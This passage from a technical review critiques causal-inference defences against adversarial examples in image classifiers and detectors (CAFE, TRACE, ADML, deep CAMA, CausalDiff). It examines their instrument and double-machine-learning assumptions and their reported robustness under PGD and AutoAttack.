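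The opponent must not be too flexible. If every data point has its own value of the instrument and g may take any value at each one, the opponent's best choice is to make g proportional to the errors. The modeller then minimizes the size of the errors, which is ordinary least squares. Bennett and colleagues warn of this problem in one standard version of the method and limit the complexity of the networks used for g. They also require that only one function h satisfy the moment conditions, because if several do, the procedure may return any of them.

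Even solving the game well may leave large errors when the instrument is weak. The main guarantee from Dikkala and colleagues covers only the error visible through the instrument, which is the average of h(x) minus the true function at each value of r. With the weak instrument from earlier, x = c + 0.1r, a slope of 3 instead of 2 gives a visible error of only 0.1 but an actual error of about 1. They need further conditions on instrument strength to bound the actual error.

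The game also does not test whether the instrument is valid. When r and c have a covariance of 0.5, it ends at the wrong slope of 3, with no sign of the error.

### How CAFE changes the game

Kim and colleagues set up the game at the network's last convolutional layer, with neural networks as both players. Let F be the features of the clean image and F_adv those of its perturbed version. The instrument is Z = F_adv − F, and the treatment is F_adv.

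No dataset labels the causal features that h is supposed to output. Kim and colleagues therefore pass the output of h through the rest of the network and compare the resulting class prediction with the image's label. In outline, their game is

min over h, max over g of E[(label − f₊(h(g(Z)))) · f₊(g(Z))]

where f₊ stands for the remaining layers. They work with log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the class probabilities, so a confident mistake costs much more than a hesitant one.

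In the econometric game, the treatment x is data and g only weights the errors, but in CAFE g also produces the input to h. It turns the feature change Z into a more harmful one, which Kim and colleagues call a counterfactual, and h has to turn that back into something the network classifies correctly. This is more like training one network to repair the damage another causes than checking whether errors are associated with an instrument. The proofs for the original game don't automatically apply to CAFE, because they take the treatment as given.

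The sign of the payoff causes another difficulty. Dikkala and colleagues require that if the opponent may play g, it may also play −g, so the maximum payoff can never fall below zero. Log-likelihoods are never positive, so when a test function is built from them, its negative is not available to the opponent. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the moment is "semi-positive".

A simplified payoff shows the possible effect. Let p be the probability of the correct class after h has repaired the features, and q the probability after g has damaged them, and let the payoff be (−ln p) · (−ln q). With q = 0.05, the payoff is about 3.6 when p is 0.3 and 0.3 when p is 0.9. The opponent is trained to make q small and the repair network to bring p close to 1, as intended. But no term is negative, so the average is zero only if every term is zero. Errors therefore can't cancel on average,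 as they did with the causal slope of 2. The repair network has to predict the label as well as possible, just as in ordinary training.

Kim and colleagues also restrict g, since it could otherwise achieve its objective by producing features unlike those of any image. Their regularizer is based on localized Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely a family of functions can fit random signs. In their tests with VGG-16 on two datasets, the regularizer narrowed the measured generalization gap and made the predictions from h less concentrated on a few classes. It may also help prevent the collapse into least squares, which is a risk here because Z is an array of features practically unique to each image.

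### What the repaired features contain

To see what h and g had learned, Kim and colleagues added four different changes to the clean features and classified the results.

| Name | Features | Accuracy compared with ordinary adversarial features |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | F + Z | — |
| Counterfactual | F + g(Z) | Lower |
| Counterfactual causal | F + h(g(Z)) | Higher |
| Adversarial causal | F + h(Z) | Higher still |

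The pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with two architectures and three attacks. Kim and colleagues report the accuracy of these combinations, where econometricians would normally report an average treatment effect.

The last two rows are less impressive than they look, because every combination includes the clean features F. If h always returned zero, F + h(Z) would equal F and the network would classify the clean image. The paper's adversarially trained ResNet-18 would then score 82.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.5% under PGD, simply because h had removed the attack. Showing that h finds something causal would require comparing F + h(Z) with F alone.

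The same caution applies to pictures that visualize the features. Those made from F + h(Z) show recognizable objects, as expected, because they include F. The counterfactual ones are more informative. In one ImageNet example, red flowers turned into a hen's comb and the surrounding patterns into feathers, and in another, people took on the features of langur monkeys. So g had learned to push features towards specific wrong classes, using whatever in the picture already resembled them. A strong attack on an adversarially trained network might do something similar.

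### Turning the features into a training term

The repair network can't run once the classifier is deployed, because its input is the difference between the features of the perturbed and clean images. In deployment, the defender has only one image and doesn't know whether anyone has altered it. A defender who also had the clean image could classify it directly and wouldn't need the repair network.

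Kim and colleagues therefore use h only during training. They first search for a small change to the clean image X that reproduces the prediction from the repaired features:

δ_causal = argmin over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ γ of KL( f₊(F + h(Z)) ‖ f(X + δ) )

Here f is the whole network, and γ is the same kind of budget that limits an attacker. This step is called causal inversion. It resembles a PGD attack run to help the network, since the repaired features mostly lead to the correct label. The step also keeps the target realistic, because h alone can output features that no image within the budget would produce.

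The final training objective then adds one term to an existing defence:

min over f of E[ max over ‖ε‖∞ ≤ γ of L_defence + KL( f₊(F_causal) ‖ f₊(F_adv) ) ]

F_causal denotes the features of the inverted image X + δ_causal. L_defence is the loss of the adversarial training method the defender already uses.

Suppose the network assigns "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1 for the inverted image, but 0.3 and 0.7 for the perturbed image. The extra term is about 0.79. If training raises the "dog" probability for the perturbed image to 0.6, the term falls to 0.23. The network therefore learns to predict the same class probabilities for an attacked image as for a slightly improved version of the original.

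If h returned zero, the best δ_causal would also be zero, and the extra term would pull predictions on perturbed images towards those on clean ones. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, already includes this kind of term, so CAFE differs from it only to the extent that the inverted images make better targets than the clean ones. They may well be better, since h learned from correct labels and the clean predictions contain mistakes, but a target can be better without being causal. The order of training may be another ordinary source of improvement. Kim and colleagues obtain the inverted images first and then train networks from scratch, so a new network may benefit from what an earlier one learned.

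The appendix to the CAFE paper includes an ablation that drops the inversion to find the source of the gains. This can measure what inversion contributes, but judging the causal features themselves would take a separate run with the clean images as targets and everything else unchanged. The team has published its code, so others could try this.

### Checking the three instrument conditions

Unlike Tang and colleagues or Hua and colleagues, Kim and colleagues quantified all three instrument conditions, testing three architectures on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results are typical.

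| Condition | Quantity measured | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Accuracy from adversarial features | 44.8% | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| Exclusion | Accuracy from the feature change Z alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Relevance | Correlation of Z with adversarial features | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

**Independence.** The first row matches the networks' ordinary robust accuracy under PGD, as do the corresponding figures for the other two datasets. These accuracies don't show that Z is independent of the outcome errors, because a network can classify 46.5% of attacked images correctly whether or not the attacks are related to hidden causes of its errors. Kim and colleagues infer independence from the existence of some robustness, reasoning that adversarial training amounts to satisfying the moment condition for Z.

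Z and the confounders are probably related. PGD computes the perturbation from the image, the label and the network's weights. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's raw outputs is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot correct label, so each step depends on the network's prediction error. PGD exploits non-robust features, which are the most plausible of the confounders that Kim and colleagues propose. If an image contains a faint pattern that the network relies on, the pattern affects Z.

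The equation F_adv = F + Z has the same form as x = c + r in the linear example, with the clean features F in place of the confounder c and Z in place of r. There, r worked as an instrument because it was drawn independently of c. PGD computes the perturbation from the image, so Z can depend on F. Random noise would restore independence, but it would be a weak instrument because it would move the features far less than an optimized perturbation of the same size.

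**Exclusion.** For the second row, Kim and colleagues passed Z through the remaining layers without the clean features. They interpret the 0.0% accuracy as evidence that Z contains nothing useful for prediction, but guesses unrelated to the label would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. A classifier that is always wrong provides information because each guess rules out one class. This reduces uncertainty about the label from log₂ 10 (3.32 bits) to at most log₂ 9 (3.17 bits), so Z carries at least 0.15 bits about the label. A network trained to read labels from Z could probably extract more. The repair network trains on this kind of input with the correct labels as its target, so it may learn to recognize which class an attack is leading away from.

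Exclusion can hold even if Z contains information about the label. A valid instrument normally predicts the outcome through the treatment, as living near a college may predict earnings through schooling. Exclusion depends on whether Z adds information about the label once the treatment and the confounders are fixed, and accuracy from Z alone doesn't measure that.

The paper's formal condition is that Z and the outcome are independent given the treatment and the outcome error. If the error is the part of the outcome that h does not explain, the treatment and the error together determine the outcome exactly, so the condition holds for every possible Z. Whether Z is a valid instrument then depends on the separate independence condition, which has the weakest support.

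**Relevance** is the easiest condition to accept, since a perturbation that changed no features would not change the model's prediction. The correlation between Z and the treatment adds little evidence, because the treatment is the sum of the clean features and Z. If the clean features and Z were uncorrelated and had equal variance, Z would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the sum.

A correlation of 0.9 may even count against the instrument. If F and Z were unrelated, Z would need about four times the variance of the clean features to produce it. That is a lot for a perturbation of 8/255 in a network trained to resist such perturbations. If Z varies less than that, it must be positively correlated with the clean features, which violates the independence condition. How the team pooled the many features into one correlation could affect this calculation, but a high value is not evidence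 that both conditions hold.

Kim and colleagues also assume homogeneity, meaning that the effect stays consistently high across all images. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' observation, at the start of their ADML paper, that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely between classes and that the same classes stayed vulnerable across architectures and training methods.

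### Gains under AutoAttack

The measured gains don't depend on the causal argument, which is weak. CAFE is easier to evaluate than CiiV or CausalIB because its final classifier is an ordinary network with no masks or noise at test time, so no added randomness interferes with AutoAttack's gradients. Kim and colleagues also compared every CAFE network with one trained using the same defence without CAFE.

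They started from five forms of adversarial training: the plain version; TRADES; MART, which emphasises images that the network already misclassifies; AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images; and HELP, which is designed to balance clean and robust accuracy better. The perturbation budget was 8/255. Each cell gives the accuracy without and with CAFE.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean | PGD, 30 steps | AutoAttack l∞ |
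|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.0% → 82.6% | 46.5% → 50.7% | 43.0% → 46.2% |
| TRADES | 83.0% → 80.7% | 49.8% → 51.4% | 46.1% → 46.7% |
| MART | 83.5% → 82.1% | 50.1% → 51.9% | 45.5% → 46.2% |
| AWP | 81.2% → 81.5% | 51.6% → 54.2% | 46.9% → 47.8% |
| HELP | 80.5% → 80.6% | 52.1% → 54.5% | 47.4% → 48.5% |

On this network, CAFE improved all five, but the average gain fell from 2.5 points under PGD to 1.3 under AutoAttack, the stronger test. For TRADES, CAFE added 0.6 points but reduced clean accuracy by 2.3 points, a trade-off not everyone would accept.

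Plain adversarial training gains far more from CAFE than the other methods. With CAFE it reaches 46.2%, practically the same as TRADES without CAFE. We would expect this if CAFE's extra term mostly had the same effect as the one in TRADES, which makes predictions on perturbed images agree with those on a cleaner version. The same pattern appears on WideResNet-34-10, where CAFE raises plain adversarial training from 45.6% to 49.5% and TRADES without CAFE reaches 49.0%.

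The other two datasets fit this explanation less well. On SVHN with ResNet-18, CAFE added 2.3 points to plain adversarial training under AutoAttack and 2.4 to TRADES. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it added 1.7 and 2.2. If CAFE merely duplicated the TRADES term, it should have added less to TRADES on these datasets too. The inverted images probably provide something that clean images don't, such as corrected predictions for images that the network would otherwise get wrong.

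Across the five defences, three architectures and three datasets, CAFE raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all 45 comparisons, by between 0.6 and 3.9 points. The results table gives one figure per network and doesn't report variation between training runs, so a single gain of 0.6 points is weak evidence of improvement. Gains in all 45 comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance, even though the comparisons share datasets and methods. The ADML paper allows a further comparison with several of these baselines. CAFE also requires extra training steps, which increase the computation it needs.

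### From small perturbations to patches

*TRACE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from CAFE and ADML, applies the same approach to object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them. The method defends against adversarial patches, which are visible printed patterns that can make a detector miss an object. As before, the instrument is the features with the attack minus the features without it, and the method uses h, g and an inversion step. *TRACE* fine-tunes an existing detector instead of training one from scratch.

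The team argues that the instrument conditions hold but offers no measurements to support this. Their argument for independence is partly sound, because the location, angle and brightness of a patch come from outside the picture, and choosing them at random would provide a random source of variation. But the feature change also depends on the image behind the patch and on the pattern printed on it, which attackers optimize against a detector. The team also argues that the instrument can't be correlated with outcome errors, because those errors arise mainly in later stages of the detector than the instrument does. But those later stages receive the altered features as input, so a correlation is quite possible.

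A more basic problem is that the paper names location, rotation and brightness as the three main confounders, then derives the instrument from the same three properties. An instrument has to be independent of the confounders, so these properties can't serve as both. They look more like ordinary sources of variation that a robust detector should handle, in which case no instrument is needed.

The experiments suggest that the fine-tuning helps with such variation. The team moved, rotated and brightened patches on 500 single-object images and recorded the detector's confidence. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, which had used rotations of up to 30°, often left the detector weaker beyond that range, while the *TRACE* detector's confidence stayed more even. The tests included both training patches and newly generated ones. The team also tested the detectors with a webcam in a mock unmanned shop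 selling 21 kinds of snack. Both fine-tuned detectors kept detecting the object in four of the five cases shown, and only the *TRACE* detector did in the other.

Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered performance on clean images. The standard score here is mAP50, which measures detection quality from 0 to 1 and counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough.

| Clean images, mAP50 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 |
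|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.658 | 0.681 |
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| *TRACE* | 0.538 | 0.580 |

*TRACE* ties with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on the older detector, YOLOv5, and loses less on YOLOv8. Lee and colleagues suggest that YOLOv8 depends more on its backbone, the part of the detector that extracts features, and so benefits more from changes there. They also acknowledge that the method has many settings to tune, including the inversion's budget, step size and number of steps, and that they tested it on only two detectors from one family.

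## The perturbation as a treatment: adversarial double machine learning

CiiV, CausalIB and CAFE use instruments because they assume confounders that nobody can measure. ADML treats the clean image as the confounder and so can adjust for it directly. Double machine learning can make this adjustment when the confounder is too complicated for a simple formula.

### Regression on residuals

The method starts from the partially linear model, which Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, write as

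Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

Y is the outcome, D the treatment and X the measured confounders. U and V are noise, and θ is the effect of interest. The functions g and m can have almost any shape, and researchers fit them only to keep the confounders from distorting the estimate of θ.

They first use any machine learning method to predict Y from X and D from X. They then subtract the predictions and regress what remains of Y on what remains of D:

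θ̂ = Σ V̂ᵢ · (Yᵢ − ℓ̂(Xᵢ)) / Σ V̂ᵢ²

Here ℓ̂ is the prediction of Y from X alone, and V̂ = D − m̂(X) is the part of the treatment that X does not predict. In the earlier linear example, x = c + r and y = 2x + 3c. With c measured, the best prediction of x is c, leaving a residual of r, and the best prediction of y is 5c, leaving a residual of 2r. Regressing 2r on r gives a slope of 2, the true effect.

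A simpler approach is to estimate g, subtract it from Y, and regress the result on D. But machine learning methods usually shrink their predictions to avoid overfitting, and the resulting error carries over to the estimate of θ. Suppose that every prediction in the example is 10% too small. The simple approach then subtracts 2.7c from y instead of 3c and estimates the effect as 2.15, when it is 2. The residual approach leaves 2r + 0.5c of y and r + 0.1c of x, and regressing the first on the second gives 2.03. If the predictions are only 1% too small, the simple approach is off by 0.015 and the residual approach by 0.0003. The simple approach's error shrinks tenfold, in line with the prediction errors, while the residual approach's shrinks about a hundredfold because it depends on the product of two prediction errors. Statisticians call this insensitivity to small prediction errors Neyman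 orthogonality.

Overfitting causes a different bias. A flexible model may fit some of the noise in its training observations. If the model for y fits a fifth of what c can't explain, it predicts 5c + 0.4r for those observations, which leaves only 1.6r and lowers the estimated effect to 1.6. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which such a bias ruins the estimate even though the prediction model is otherwise excellent. To avoid this, they fit the prediction models on one half of the data and compute the residuals on the other half, whose noise had no influence on the models. They then swap the halves and average the two estimates, a procedure called cross-fitting.

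In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) stress that the method does not make an effect causal by itself and cannot replace careful reasoning about assumptions. For the average effect of a yes-or-no treatment, they list two assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that treatment is as good as random among cases with the same X. Overlap means that every value of X occurs both with and without treatment. In the linear example, if r never varied, x would equal c exactly, both residuals would be zero, and the formula would give 0/0.

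### From an effect to a training loss

Let t be the perturbation that PGD generates from the clean image x. Lee and colleagues, who count t as a treatment only if it makes the network err, connect their setup to the partially linear model with a Taylor expansion, which for a single input value is

f(x + t) = f(x) + f′(x) · t + ½f″(x) · t² + …

They call the coefficients of the powers of t the causal parameter. These coefficients are the network's derivatives and vary from image to image, whereas θ in the partially linear model is one number for the whole population.

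To estimate the effect, they use a formula from the literature on nonlinear treatment effects:

E[y | do(t)] = E[ f(x + t) + (y − f(x + t)) / p(t | x) ]

The first term is the network's prediction. The second corrects its errors, with more weight where the perturbation is rare for that image. Differentiating with respect to t, while holding y and p fixed, gives

θ̂ = −E[ (1/p − 1) · ∂f(x + t)/∂t ]

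This is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input, multiplied by a weight. Lee and colleagues cannot calculate p, the distribution of perturbations for a given image, so they replace it with the network's confidence in the wrong class it chose.

Shrinking θ̂ directly would require differentiating a very large gradient a second time. They therefore minimize a loss that is much cheaper to compute:

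E[ (1/p − 1) · L(f(x + t), y) + L(f(x), y) ]

where L is cross-entropy and y the correct label. Training begins with an adversarially trained network and runs for ten more epochs. Each step works as follows:

1. Run PGD on every image in the batch and split the batch into halves.
2. On the first half, compute the loss of an existing defence, such as plain adversarial training or TRADES.
3. On the second half, keep only the images that the network misclassifies after the attack, and compute the weighted loss for them.
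4. Add the two losses and update the network.

The table shows what the weight does to three failures. The probabilities of the correct class are invented.

| Confidence in wrong class, p | Weight, 1/p − 1 | Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.94 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

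In practice, ADML is adversarial training that concentrates on low-confidence mistakes. Ordinary cross-entropy is highest for confident mistakes, but ADML gives them the least weight. With ten classes, a wrong prediction must have a confidence of at least 0.1, so the weight never exceeds 9.

The code has to treat the weight as a constant when it computes gradients. With two classes, the weighted loss falls from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 0.26 at p = 0.9, so if gradients also passed through the weight, training could lower the loss by making the network more confident in its mistakes.

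Minimising the loss is also different from minimising the effect it replaces. A network that labelled both a dog and its perturbed version "cat", with equal confidence, would show no effect of the perturbation but would have a high loss. Minimising the loss trains the network to label both images correctly, as adversarial training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images would.

Other researchers have reweighted examples in adversarial training without a causal argument. According to *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023), GAIRAT weights each example by its approximate distance from the boundary between classes. Researchers have not agreed on which examples to emphasize, since the method MART concentrates on examples that another method, FAT, tries to avoid.

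### Does ADML estimate a causal effect?

As with CiiV's masks, the true label does not respond to the perturbation, so ADML can only measure the network's sensitivity. Measuring this takes no causal inference, because a trainer can run the network on the same image with and without the perturbation and subtract one output from the other. The clean image can't confound the comparison because it is the same in both runs. In a drug study, a patient either takes a dose or does not, so researchers have to compare different patients and adjust for their differences.

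Overlap is also nearly absent. For a given image and network, the perturbation varies only with PGD's random starting point. Different starting points may produce somewhat different perturbations, but these cover a tiny part of what the budget allows. The image therefore explains almost all of the treatment, as in the linear example when r barely varies.

Choosing only successful perturbations creates a further problem because it selects cases by their outcome. The model requires the errors u = y − f(x + t) to average zero for every image and perturbation. But when the network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, so the error for that class is at least 0.5 in every case that ADML counts as treated. Lee and colleagues interpret the zero-average condition as the goal of adversarial training with unlimited data, and use PGD training on the first half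 of the batch as a milder substitute, but the selected failures still violate the condition.

The weight has an even weaker basis. If the errors did average zero, the correction term in the formula for E[y | do(t)] would vanish at every t, and the effect would be the plain gradient. ADML instead estimates the negative of that gradient at p = 0.5, and zero at p = 1. The estimates differ from the gradient because ADML holds y fixed while t changes, which gives the correction term a slope that it should not have on average. The sign doesn't affect training, since the aim is to reduce the effect's magnitude. But the factor 1/p − 1, the distinctive part of ADML's loss, comes entirely from holding y fixed.

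Replacing p with a confidence also changes its meaning. Perturbations are continuous, so p(t | x) is a density, and its value depends on the units of measurement. Suppose perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image were spread evenly over the 8/255 budget. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the density would be about 10^3694 and the weight practically −1, whereas with pixel values from 0 to 255, the density would be almost zero and the weight about 10^3699. A confidence between 0.1 and 1 avoids these extreme values, but it measures the probability the network assigns to its wrong answer rather than how often PGD would produce that perturbation.

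ADML also splits samples differently from double machine learning. Chernozhukov and colleagues fit the prediction models on one part of the data and estimate the effect on another. In ADML, both halves of a batch update the same network in the same step, and that network has already trained on the full training set. The split therefore can't remove the bias that it removes in double machine learning, although it may help training in some other way.

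### Robustness under AutoAttack

Like CAFE, ADML adds no randomness at test time, so the standard version of AutoAttack is a suitable test. Lee and colleagues added ADML to four defences and tested eight architectures, including four vision transformers (ViT and DeiT in two sizes each). Each cell in the table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy without and with ADML, at a budget of 8/255.

| Network and defence | Clean | PGD, 30 steps | AutoAttack l∞ |
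|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 83.1% → 84.5% | 51.9% → 60.8% | 49.5% → 55.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, AWP | 85.9% → 88.2% | 58.9% → 67.4% | 56.8% → 63.1% |
| ViT-S/16, plain adversarial training | 83.5% → 88.1% | 47.3% → 55.1% | 44.7% → 50.7% |
| ViT-S/16, AWP | 84.9% → 88.0% | 52.3% → 54.3% | 49.9% → 49.5% |
| DeiT-B/16, TRADES | 85.4% → 90.2% | 51.7% → 60.4% | 50.2% → 57.6% |

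ADML raised accuracy under AutoAttack in 95 of 96 comparisons across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The exception is ViT-S/16 with AWP on CIFAR-10, where it made almost no difference. Clean accuracy also rose in every CIFAR-10 comparison, but it often fell on the other two datasets. With ResNet-18 and plain adversarial training, for example, it dropped from 59.1% to 56.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.5% to 57.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

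The gains persisted when Lee and colleagues started from stronger networks that had also trained on synthetic images from diffusion models. The best of these, a WideResNet-28-10, improved its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 64.0% to 70.5%.

PGD overstates the gains. For the four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the average gain is 9.2 points under PGD and 5.6 under AutoAttack. The weighting may explain part of the difference. A failure with p = 0.34 lies close to the boundary between two classes, so a small change in the network can correct it under PGD, but a somewhat stronger attack may bring the failure back.

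Even 5.6 points is a large gain from ten more epochs of training. All these figures, including those for the networks without ADML, come from the team's own runs, so replication by another group would be especially valuable.

### What the ablations isolate

Lee and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on Tiny-ImageNet.

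| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 49.5% | 28.8% |
| Full ADML | 55.6% | 34.6% |
| Without sample splitting | 51.0% | 30.1% |
| Successful and unsuccessful perturbations | 49.2% | 32.7% |
| Unsuccessful perturbations only | 49.1% | 28.9% |

The last row is evidence that extra epochs alone do not produce the gain. Concentrating on failures clearly matters on CIFAR-10, where including the unsuccessful perturbations removes the whole improvement. Including them on Tiny-ImageNet leaves about two thirds of the improvement.

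Sample splitting accounts for most of the gain on both datasets, which is surprising because it has little in common with cross-fitting. It may help because it determines which images receive which loss. The first half of each batch keeps training the network on all kinds of perturbed images, while the second half focuses training on its failures. Removing the split may change the balance between the two losses. A random split with different proportions, or two separate batches, could show whether the balance or the separation is responsible.

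These experiments vary the split and the selection of perturbations but not the weight. A run that gave every failure a weight of 1 would show how much the weight 1/p − 1 contributes. If it performed as well as ADML, the gains would come from training on failures and not from the formula for the treatment effect.

### Weak classes and the size of the causal parameter

Lee and colleagues set out to help the classes that stay vulnerable under every defence. They measured average accuracy under PGD for the weakest 10%, 30% and 50% of classes on four datasets, including ImageNet with a budget of 2/255, and found that ADML improved on plain adversarial training. This is encouraging because an average over all classes can hide one that an attacker defeats almost every time. But PGD overstated ADML's gains on CIFAR-10, so AutoAttack might show a smaller improvement for the weak classes too.

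They also calculated the magnitude of θ̂ after ADML as a percentage of what it was after plain adversarial training. With ResNet-18, it fell to 67% on CIFAR-10 and to 6.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, yet accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about six points on both. With DeiT-B/16 on Tiny-ImageNet, it fell to 2%, but AutoAttack still reduced accuracy by 37 points, from 77.6% to 40.5%, compared with 45 points before ADML. This suggests that θ̂ doesn't measure the harm that perturbations do, because a fall to 2% would then have made attacks on that network almost harmless.

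The estimate can shrink for reasons largely unrelated to robustness. If the confidence of a wrong prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the gradient stays the same, θ̂ becomes nine times smaller, even though the network is more confident in the wrong class. Extreme confidence also makes the gradient vanish, as in gradient masking. The accuracies under AutoAttack are therefore much better evidence of ADML's robustness than the fall in its causal parameter.

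## Interventions without an instrument: masking, background correction and generative models

Some causal defences use no instrument and intervene directly on pixels, on the background of a photograph, or on a hidden variable in a model of how images are generated. Pixels are easy to set, but backgrounds and hidden variables are harder because they must first be observed or estimated.

### Masking pixels

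Two years before CiiV, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) treated masking as an intervention in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*. They mask or perturb pixels and calculate a causal effect from the changed prediction and from features inside the network. In the simplest such calculation, if a hypothetical network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 for a whole picture and 0.55 with the head masked, the head has an effect of 0.35. The graph is just pixels → prediction, and it needs no adjustment formula because nothing hidden affects both the pixels and the network's output.

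Yang and colleagues suggested that these effects could help detect adversarial images, since the effects look different under gradient-based attacks. *CausAdv* (2024) describes a later detector that scores a network's filters by causal importance and flags images whose scores are unusually distributed. On ImageNet, it easily detected images from BIM, an iterated form of FGSM. Images from the Carlini–Wagner attack and Square Attack were harder to detect, although those attacks also fooled the classifier less often. An attacker who knows about the detector could try to fool the classifier while keeping the scores normal, which would be a harder test of the detector than a standard attack.

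Masking can also serve as a defence without any causal theory. *ME-Net* (2019) keeps each pixel with a certain probability, sets the rest to zero, and reconstructs the missing values from those that remain. The network trains on several reconstructions of each image. At test time, it classifies one reconstruction made with a new random mask. The method is close to CiiV's masking with a reconstruction step added.

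### Deep CAMA: the manipulation as a variable

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave the manipulation a variable of its own. In their model, deep CAMA (deep causal manipulation augmented model), an image X has three independent causes: its class Y, a manipulation M such as a shift or rotation, and everything else, Z, such as a person's handwriting. The model is

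p(x, y, z, m) = p(m) · p(z) · p(y) · p(x | y, z, m)

A valid attack, by their definition, is an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z alone. Since no arrow points into M, setting it is equivalent to observing it:

p(x, y | do(m = 0)) = p(x, y | m = 0)

Training on clean images therefore fixes m at 0 and maximizes a lower bound on this probability. To classify an image, the model estimates M and Z, then uses Bayes' rule to find the class that best explains the image. It can then treat a 7 near the edge of the frame as a shifted 7 instead of an unfamiliar shape.

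At test time, the method also fine-tunes the parts of the network that handle M, using unlabelled test images. For a vertical shift, 1% of the shifted images was enough. This works well for shifts because every image moves in the same way, whereas an attacker computes a different perturbation for each image.

On MNIST, deep CAMA was much more accurate than an ordinary network under FGSM and PGD, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 points. But if the attacker computed the adversarial images before fine-tuning, those images targeted a network that had since changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design excludes gradient-based attacks. These attacks depend on both the label and the network, so they add arrows into M that the model's causal graph leaves out.

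The strongest reported test came later, in *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). On CIFAR-10, the model reached 32.19% accuracy on clean images and 3.38% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The approach evidently struggled with small photographs even without an attack.

### CausalDiff: inferring the causes of an image

CausalDiff also models how images arise, but it uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can thereby estimate how probable an image is. Its graph has two hidden causes. S stands for the features that determine the label, such as a horse's eyes and ears, and Z for the rest, such as the colour of its coat and the background. The two are independent of each other, both shape the image, and only S affects the label:

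Z → X ← S → Y

As in *CausalAdv*, a classifier should use S, the common cause of image and label. It therefore has nothing to adjust for, and its task is to infer S and ignore Z.

An encoder estimates s and z from each training image, and the diffusion model uses both to remove noise. The loss is

L = denoising error + 0.01 · cross-entropy(y, s) + 0.00001 · I(S; Z) + 0.01 · KL

The third term uses an estimated upper bound on the mutual information between S and Z, and the KL term is a bottleneck like the one in VIB. Zhang and colleagues derive the third term by expanding the information that S and Z together carry about X and Y. But for their graph, the expansion is

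I(X, Y; S, Z) = I(X; S, Z) + I(Y; S) − I(X; Y)

which has no I(S; Z) in it. That term is better understood as an added penalty that pushes the encoder towards the independence that the graph assumes. It does seem to help. Without the purification step described below, accuracy under the l∞ version of AutoAttack was 69.14% with the penalty and 65.04% without it.

The assumption that S and Z are independent fits photographs poorly. If dogs often stand on grass, the background is related to the class, so S and Z are dependent. Penalizing their dependence might move the grass into S, where the classifier would treat it as a cause of the label. By assumption, this graph also excludes confounding by background, which is the main concern behind several other causal defences.

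At test time, CausalDiff classifies an image in three steps:

1. Alter the image in five small steps that make it more probable under the diffusion model. This is called purification.
2. Start from the encoder's estimates of s and z, and adjust them in ten steps so that the diffusion model explains the purified image better.
3. Predict the label from s alone.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results with budgets of 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2. The StAdv attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The robust diffusion classifier is an earlier defence that also uses a diffusion model at test time.

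| CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack l∞ | AutoAttack l2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (l∞) with synthetic images | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% |
| CausalDiff without step 2 | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% |
| CausalDiff without step 1 | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% |
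| Encoder's s only | 91.99% | 0.00% | 0.00% | not reported |

CausalDiff beat adversarial training by 12 points under the l∞ attack, a larger gain than any in the earlier sections. In the same comparison, two versions of *CausalAdv* scored only 8.76% and 24.36%.

The last row is hard to reconcile with the causal explanation. The encoder produces the supposedly causal features in a single pass, and a classifier that uses them has no robustness. All the measured robustness therefore depends on test-time optimization. Separating S from Z does not protect the classifier by itself, though it may make that optimization more useful, as the four-point gain from the penalty suggests.

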